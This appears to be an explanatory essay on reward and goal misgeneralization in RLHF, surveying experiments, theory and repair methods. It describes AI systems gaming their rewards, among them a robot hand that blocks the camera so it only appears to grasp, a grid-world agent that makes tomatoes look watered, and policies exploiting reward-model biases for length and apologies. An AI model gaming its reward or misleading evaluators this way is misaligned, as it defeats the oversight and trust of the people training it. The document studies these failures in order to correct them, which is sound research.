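In goal misgeneralization, the policy learns the wrong goal even though the reward is correct. Suppose the reward model has learned exactly $2 \times \text{quality}$, but every training prompt is a hard question for which longer answers are better. The policy could score well by learning to write long answers, and might then write five paragraphs when asked for the capital of France. New labels for the reward model would not help, since it already gives those five paragraphs a low score. The policy needs training on easy questions.

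*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the standard demonstration. In the video game CoinRun, an agent's only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

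*CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, shows that the coin mattered little. The agent picked it up in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the policy must still be capable of the intended task, so an agent that gets stuck or acts at random is a different kind of failure. One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, it kept following and repeatedly incurred penalties, even though its past rewards were among its inputs.

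Goal misgeneralization has the same structure as reward misgeneralization, except that the policy learns the wrong rule. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built grid worlds where the reward model can learn the wrong rule instead. An agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success, so a reward model can learn to reward calm water. The agent can then earn the reward by standing still anywhere.

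Langosco and colleagues suggest in a footnote that scoring the bad behaviour with the reward used in training can show whether the reward or the policy is at fault. The fault is in the reward if the score is high and in the policy if it is low. The score should be compared with that of good behaviour on the same task, because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary.

Tien and colleagues' experiments include both outcomes. In the reaching task, the learned reward was wrong because it scored the spinning arm higher than a successful reach. In HalfCheetah with the largest dataset, the learned reward gave the poor policy 191 and the good one 816, so the reward model was not at fault. Weak reinforcement learning is a more likely cause of the poor policy than goal misgeneralization.

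Using the actual reward is important for this test. Many reinforcement learning methods also train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow a given situation. Langosco and colleagues found that their critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. Someone who scored the agent's behaviour with the critic would wrongly conclude that the reward was at fault.

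A high score also doesn't identify what went wrong with the reward, because misspecification, label noise and misgeneralization can all produce one. A second check is to show the bad behaviour to the original evaluators under the original conditions. If they dislike it and the reward model scores it highly, the reward model has failed to predict their judgment. If they like it too, the problem is in their judgments or in what they want.

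### Cases on the boundary

If evaluators really do favour long answers, their labels are correct by their own standard, and a reward model that favours length has learned the right thing from them. A company that dislikes the result needs different evaluators or instructions, not a reward model that generalizes better. If the evaluators favour length only when they are in a hurry, and would choose the shorter answer after reading both properly, the labels are wrong. If they like longer answers up to a page but the reward model keeps giving higher scores up to ten pages, the reward model has misgeneralized. Gao and colleagues report that optimized policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

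The same uncertainty applies to a case in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), where a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies and the policy exploited this. The reward model favored apologies before policy training began, so overoptimization didn't cause the problem. But some evaluators may have liked apologies, in which case the reward model may have learned the preference from their feedback.

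Mistaken human judgments mostly explain one well-known failure that resembles misgeneralization. Researchers trained a robot hand from human feedback to grasp an object, and evaluators judged its attempts from two-dimensional images. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators couldn't see the difference, so they would have approved of this behaviour if asked again. The reward model had correctly predicted their mistaken judgments. If it received the same images, its inputs were inadequate as well. More comparisons from that camera would not have helped, but a second camera could have.

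*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open reward model trained on a public set of 160,800 human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. In 26% of these comparisons, the model gave the higher score to the answer the human had rejected. Because these errors are on its own training data, they show that the model hasn't fitted the data, which isn't misgeneralization as defined here.

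To find out whether the labels were to blame, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same pairs. It had no preference in 73% of them. When it had one, it agreed with the human on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of those the reward model ranked wrongly both times. Bad labels would produce this pattern, but so would a bias that the two language models shared and the humans didn't. Revel and colleagues say that either noisy comparisons or an inaccurate reward model could explain the errors, which were more common when the two answers were similar.

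Another of their tests is closer to misgeneralization. They had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the original labels fell from 74% to 71%. This small drop counts as an error only if the humans would have kept their preferences after the change of tone.

### Can anyone separate the causes in practice?

These cases suggest a serious objection. Whether a label is correct depends on the evaluator's true reward, which nobody can observe outside synthetic experiments. In any other setting, an error that looks like misgeneralization might come from bad labels.

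Shah and colleagues faced this problem with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They suspected that the model had seen few harmful questions in training and had learned to be informative even when the answer was harmful. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first, and one InstructGPT author guessed that labellers had disagreed about such answers. Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

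The usual reply is that the causes call for different repairs, so developers can learn something about the cause by trying them. They can have careful evaluators relabel the old pairs, collect labels for the new outputs, add inputs, stop training earlier, or vary the policy's prompts. Developers don't need to know the true reward to try these repairs, but someone still has to recognise that the behaviour has improved.

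However, a successful repair doesn't prove what the cause was. In the itch-scratching task, the reward model already had all the information it needed. Performance still rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input stating whether the robot had scratched the itch, as it might have if that information had been missing. Similarly, new comparisons between padded and original answers would fix the original example, but if the evaluators were careful, these comparisons would also help outweigh earlier mistakes about padding.

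Failed repairs are more informative than successful ones. If careful evaluators relabel all the old pairs and the retrained reward model still prefers padded answers that the evaluators reject, mistakes in the old labels can't be the whole explanation.

The objection therefore limits what anyone can say about a particular deployed chatbot, whose faults probably have several causes. It is weaker against the claim that reward models can misgeneralize from correct labels, because the labels in the synthetic experiments are correct by construction.

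## Is the problem tractable or fundamental?

Casper and colleagues have given both answers. In the first version of their survey (July 2023), they labeled reward misgeneralization "Tractable" and goal misgeneralization, its counterpart in the policy, "Fundamental". In the revised version (September 2023), they labeled both "Fundamental" and added an appendix that briefly explains every label.

### What the label means

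Casper et al. call a problem fundamental if no form of RLHF can overcome it. They explain that better RLHF can ease many of these problems, but then write that "they could be fully addressed with RLHF". A "not" appears to be missing after "could", because the clause seems to contradict their definition, and in the next sentence they tell developers to avoid RLHF or compensate with other safety measures. The same slip occurs in the appendix.

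In their appendix, Casper et al. classify both reward and goal misgeneralization as marginal cases between tractable and fundamental, and they explain why in nearly the same words. They say developers can and should reduce both problems by collecting feedback on a better-chosen range of outputs. But a finite sample cannot perfectly represent a distribution with infinitely many possible outputs, and deployment will always differ from training.

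Casper and colleagues call reward misgeneralization fundamental, but in the appendix they label a similar problem, evaluators' careless mistakes, tractable. Careless mistakes are also a marginal case, since better working conditions reduce them but nothing eliminates them. Both problems are tractable if that means developers can reduce them, and fundamental if that means developers can never eliminate them, so either label for reward misgeneralization fits the same facts.

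The point about finite samples is also weaker than it looks, because a finite sample can determine a rule that covers every output without containing them all. In the quality-and-length example, two kinds of comparison were enough to fix both weights, and the resulting reward was right for answers of any length. That worked because the reward had a simple form with two weights. Nobody knows the right form for a real reward model, so nobody can say which comparisons would be enough.

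### Would leaving RLHF help?

If a problem is fundamental to RLHF, some other method should be able to avoid it. But the reason given in the appendix would apply to any evaluator that learns from a finite number of examples, so it isn't specific to RLHF.

The best-known alternative is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Casper and colleagues reserve the name RLHF for methods that have a reward model, so DPO counts as leaving. It starts from the formula for the best policy under the standard RLHF objective. Solving that formula for the reward gives

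$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for all answers to a prompt and so cancels out of every comparison. DPO puts this expression into the usual reward-model loss and adjusts the policy $\pi$ directly. The policy then has an implicit reward, which is high for answers that training has made more likely.

DPO therefore fits the same comparisons with the same loss, so it couldn't separate quality from length in the earlier example either.

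*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) takes a more favourable view, arguing that explicit reward models suffer from distribution shift while DPO's implicit reward stays aligned with the policy throughout training. The implicit reward matches the policy by construction, since the policy defines it, but this doesn't show that either one agrees with the evaluator. Standard DPO does have an advantage, because it trains on a fixed set of answers and so doesn't search for new ones that a reward model overrates.

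Other work suggests that DPO handles unfamiliar outputs less well. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as more sensitive to distribution shift than PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO and similar objectives sometimes can't improve a model where it is weak without making it worse where it is strong. The paper's proposed replacement has no implicit reward, but it still relies on a finite set of comparisons.

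Automatically checkable rewards avoid the problem more completely. A program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of code. This reward isn't learned from human judgments, so it can't misgeneralize from them.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained policies against learned reward models on maths problems, then checked the final answers. One of the reward models, InfoRM, was an earlier design meant to filter out irrelevant features. It was nearly as accurate as a standard reward model on test comparisons (66.1% against 67.9%). But the policy trained on it got only 48.0% of the final answers right on the two main benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for the standard reward model's policy and 66.9% before reinforcement learning. Checking the answers revealed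 this decline, which the learned reward did not show. A reward based on the final answers would have fallen too.

However, no program can check whether advice is kind or an essay is interesting, and a hand-written check can be misspecified. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a small grid world where an agent should water tomatoes. The hand-written reward counts tomatoes that look watered. Standing at a sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered, so the agent never waters them all. Even when the reward is correct, goal misgeneralization can still occur.

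Abandoning RLHF therefore removes reward misgeneralization only where developers don't need a learned evaluator. Where they do need one, the reason given in the appendix still applies, because it describes a limit on learning from examples in general.

### What a guarantee would take

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied when low error on the training distribution guarantees a good policy. They measure error against the true reward, so the problem they describe doesn't depend on wrong labels.

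Fluri and colleagues consider a setting with finitely many states and actions. The training distribution $D$ gives each state-action pair a probability. The reward model's error is its average distance from the true reward under $D$, as a fraction of the true reward's range. A policy then maximises the learned reward. Its regret is how far its true reward falls short of the best achievable, scaled so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. They call $D$ safe, for an error limit $\epsilon$ and a regret limit $L$, if every reward model with error of at most $\epsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$.

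Their first result is encouraging. If $D$ gives every state-action pair some probability, then some error limit above zero makes $D$ safe (Theorem 3.1). As the average error shrinks, the learned reward has to approach the true one everywhere, even on the rarest pair. Proposition 3.2 gives a sufficient limit:

$$\epsilon < \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot k \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L, \qquad k = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{range}\,J_R}{\mathrm{range}\,R}.$$

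Here $\mathrm{range}\,J_R$ is the gap in total reward between the best and worst policies, and $\mathrm{range}\,R$ is the gap between the largest and smallest single-step rewards. The factor $k$ depends on the environment and can't exceed 1.

In the most favourable case, $k = 1$, if the rarest pair has a probability of one in a million and the regret limit is 0.1, the error must stay below $0.707 \times 10^{-6} \times 0.1$, or about $7 \times 10^{-8}$. A reward model that was perfect everywhere else could be wrong on the rarest pair by only about 7% of the reward's range. Fluri and colleagues prove that the bound is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so a better proof wouldn't relax it much.

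In language, the rarest answer is also far less likely than one in a million. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about $10^{47}$ answers that are ten items long, so the rarest can't have a probability above $10^{-47}$. The error limit would then be below $10^{-48}$, which no test could verify.

In practice, a developer can only reduce the learned reward's average error to some fixed level, and Proposition 3.3 covers that case. Suppose a policy has regret of at least $L$, and the state-action pairs it visits have a total probability below $\epsilon$ in the training data. A learned reward could match the true reward everywhere except on those pairs, where it assigns the highest reward. Its average error would stay below $\epsilon$ because the pairs are so rare, but the bad policy would look optimal, so the training distribution is unsafe.

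Lukas Fluri's online summary of the paper illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data may include many refusals and many ordinary harmful answers, but hardly any harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could rate such answers highly with almost no increase in its training error.

Better sampling can't always fix reward model misgeneralization. According to Corollary 3.4, every training distribution is unsafe if at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies visit non-overlapping parts of the environment, where $\epsilon$ is the error limit. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, a hundred such policies are enough. The probabilities of their parts add up to at most 1, so at least one part gets no more than 1% of the data. Collecting more examples of one harmful style leaves a smaller share of the data for the others.

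The penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't restore the guarantee. Theorem 6.1 shows that RLHF remains unsafe in this sense if, for every prompt, the reference model gives a low enough probability to some bad answer. The penalty does mean that the reward model must make a larger error before such an answer becomes likely. By the formula for the best policy, an answer with a reference probability of one in a million becomes as likely as all the others together only if its learned reward is about $14\beta$ higher than theirs. The theorem requires only that a reward model with such an error could exist.

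Fluri and colleagues emphasise that this is a worst-case analysis. It counts a distribution as unsafe if a single bad reward model is possible, however unlikely training is to produce it. Deep learning often does better than its worst case, and Fluri and colleagues leave open how many real errors arise in this way. They describe their results as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. In Tien and colleagues' robot experiments, ordinary training produced reward models that had high test accuracy but led to disastrous policies, which makes the concern less hypothetical. But those experiments don't show how often this happens with chatbots.

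### What repairs achieve

A developer needs only the reward model in use to be safe, not every possible one. DIAL and the averaged reward models of McKinney and colleagues have shown that changes in training can reduce errors. More recent methods achieve larger gains in some tests, but they differ in how much developers must know about the failure beforehand.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason, such as "the cube is larger", to each comparison. Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's internal representation. It trains the model to predict the preference from differences along that direction and discourages it from using other differences.

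They tested this on simulated robot tasks with a large and a small cube, where the robot should always handle the larger one. In training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick up a cube and always blue when the task was to push one. The labels were correct by construction. The table shows how often image-based reward models ranked pairs correctly in the picking task.

| Training | Same colours as in training | Colours swapped |
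|---|---|---|
| Picking only, no reasons | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Two tasks, no reasons | 87.0% | 16.7% |
| Two tasks, with reasons | 98.0% | 70.7% |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 86.7% | 53.3% |
| Four tasks, with reasons | 98.0% | 96.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the standard reward model had mostly learned to prefer red. Some of the improvement with four tasks came from the extra tasks alone, but reasons added a lot in both settings. In a version without images, accuracy after the swap was 82.0% with a reason for every pair and 78.3% with reasons for only a quarter of them, compared with 54.0% for a standard reward model. Reasons didn't always help. On the cube-pulling task in the four-task version without images, accuracy was 86.0% with reasons and 90.7% without.

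Someone has to state the true reason for a preference, though they don't have to know that colour is the spurious feature. Hwang and colleagues generated their reasons automatically and acknowledge that human reasons may be unreliable or expensive. An evaluator who doesn't know why they prefer an answer could give the wrong reason and mislead the reward model.

**Separating causal from spurious factors.** CausalRM, a method from Yang and colleagues, splits the reward model's representation of an answer into two parts and computes the score from only one. A second network learns to predict preferences from the other part, and training changes the representation so that these predictions fail. The method doesn't require a reason for the preference or the name of the spurious feature.

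In one test of CausalRM, a spurious feature was planted in the training data by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. The reward models were then tested on pairs where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. A standard reward model's average accuracy was 70.6% when trained on unaltered data and 59.2% when trained on the altered data, while CausalRM's fell from 72.3% to 70.6%. On maths benchmarks outside the training distribution, policies trained with CausalRM got 89.6% of final answers right, against 83.1% with the standard reward model. But CausalRM was less accurate than the standard model on comparisons from the MATH benchmark (58.4% against 60.2%) and slightly less accurate on SHP, a dialogue benchmark.

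CausalRM can make better use of the evidence in the comparisons, but it can't supply evidence that is missing. If the additions were independent, the planted phrase appeared only in the rejected answer in about 4% of training pairs and gave no information about the preference in another 32%, so the data contained evidence against relying on it. In the quality-and-length example, however, length predicts every preference, so a reward model could put length in the part that determines the score and still meet all of CausalRM's training objectives.

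A sparse autoencoder translates a network's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses these features to correct a reward model without retraining it. The researchers took pairs of answers that the reward model ranked correctly, then reversed its ranking by either paraphrasing the answers or adding a warning to the better answer and a reassuring phrase to the worse one.

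The more successful of two corrections learns an adjustment to the score from examples of altered and unaltered pairs. On harmlessness comparisons, it restored the right ranking by a leading open reward model built on Llama in 81.3% of the pairs with added phrases but only 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs, and kept the right ranking for about 95% of the unaltered pairs. The method requires examples of the alteration, so a developer has to know what kind of failure to look for, though not which internal features cause it.

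**Adversarial search.** Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, use the reward model to find its own mistakes. Their method, REFORM, takes a policy trained to give good answers and repeatedly chooses words that the reward model scores low from among the policy's most likely next words. The result should be a good answer with a bad score. A policy trained on reversed preferences produces bad answers with good scores in the same way. REFORM then adds the misranked answers to the training data with the right labels and retrains the reward model.

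This is close to adding the missing comparison in the quality-and-length example, and nobody has to identify the spurious feature first. Pathmanathan and Huang looked for failures in only 5% of the training pairs. Averaged across padding, repetition, misspelling and capital letters, the retrained reward models were less affected, although they did slightly worse on capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on another. With 512 test pairs each, the drops were three and nine pairs, too few to show that retraining reduces accuracy.

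The new labels depend on the assumption that the first policy's answers are still good and the second policy's are still bad. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could check these labels. They don't claim to find every failure, and Corollary 3.4 suggests why finding them all would be difficult.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use feedback to repair a hand-written reward. They first train a policy on the reward to expose its errors. A simulated evaluator then compares the policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, and the method uses these comparisons to learn a correction to add to the reward. The training objective favours lowering rewards that were too high over changing those that already agree with the evaluator. The cycle then repeats with a new policy.

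The method matched or outperformed all the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, on the tomato task and in simulations of motorway traffic, pandemic lockdowns and insulin treatment. Nobody had to identify the error in advance, but the method needs new comparisons in every round. The initial fault was misspecification, so these results are only indirect evidence about misgeneralization. But they show that feedback on a policy's own behaviour can correct a reward where the policy exploits it, and this kind of repair still counts as RLHF.

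Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually got worse in the insulin simulation. They don't identify the cause, but the correction was learned from a finite set of comparisons, and longer training could have led the policy to behavior those comparisons didn't cover.
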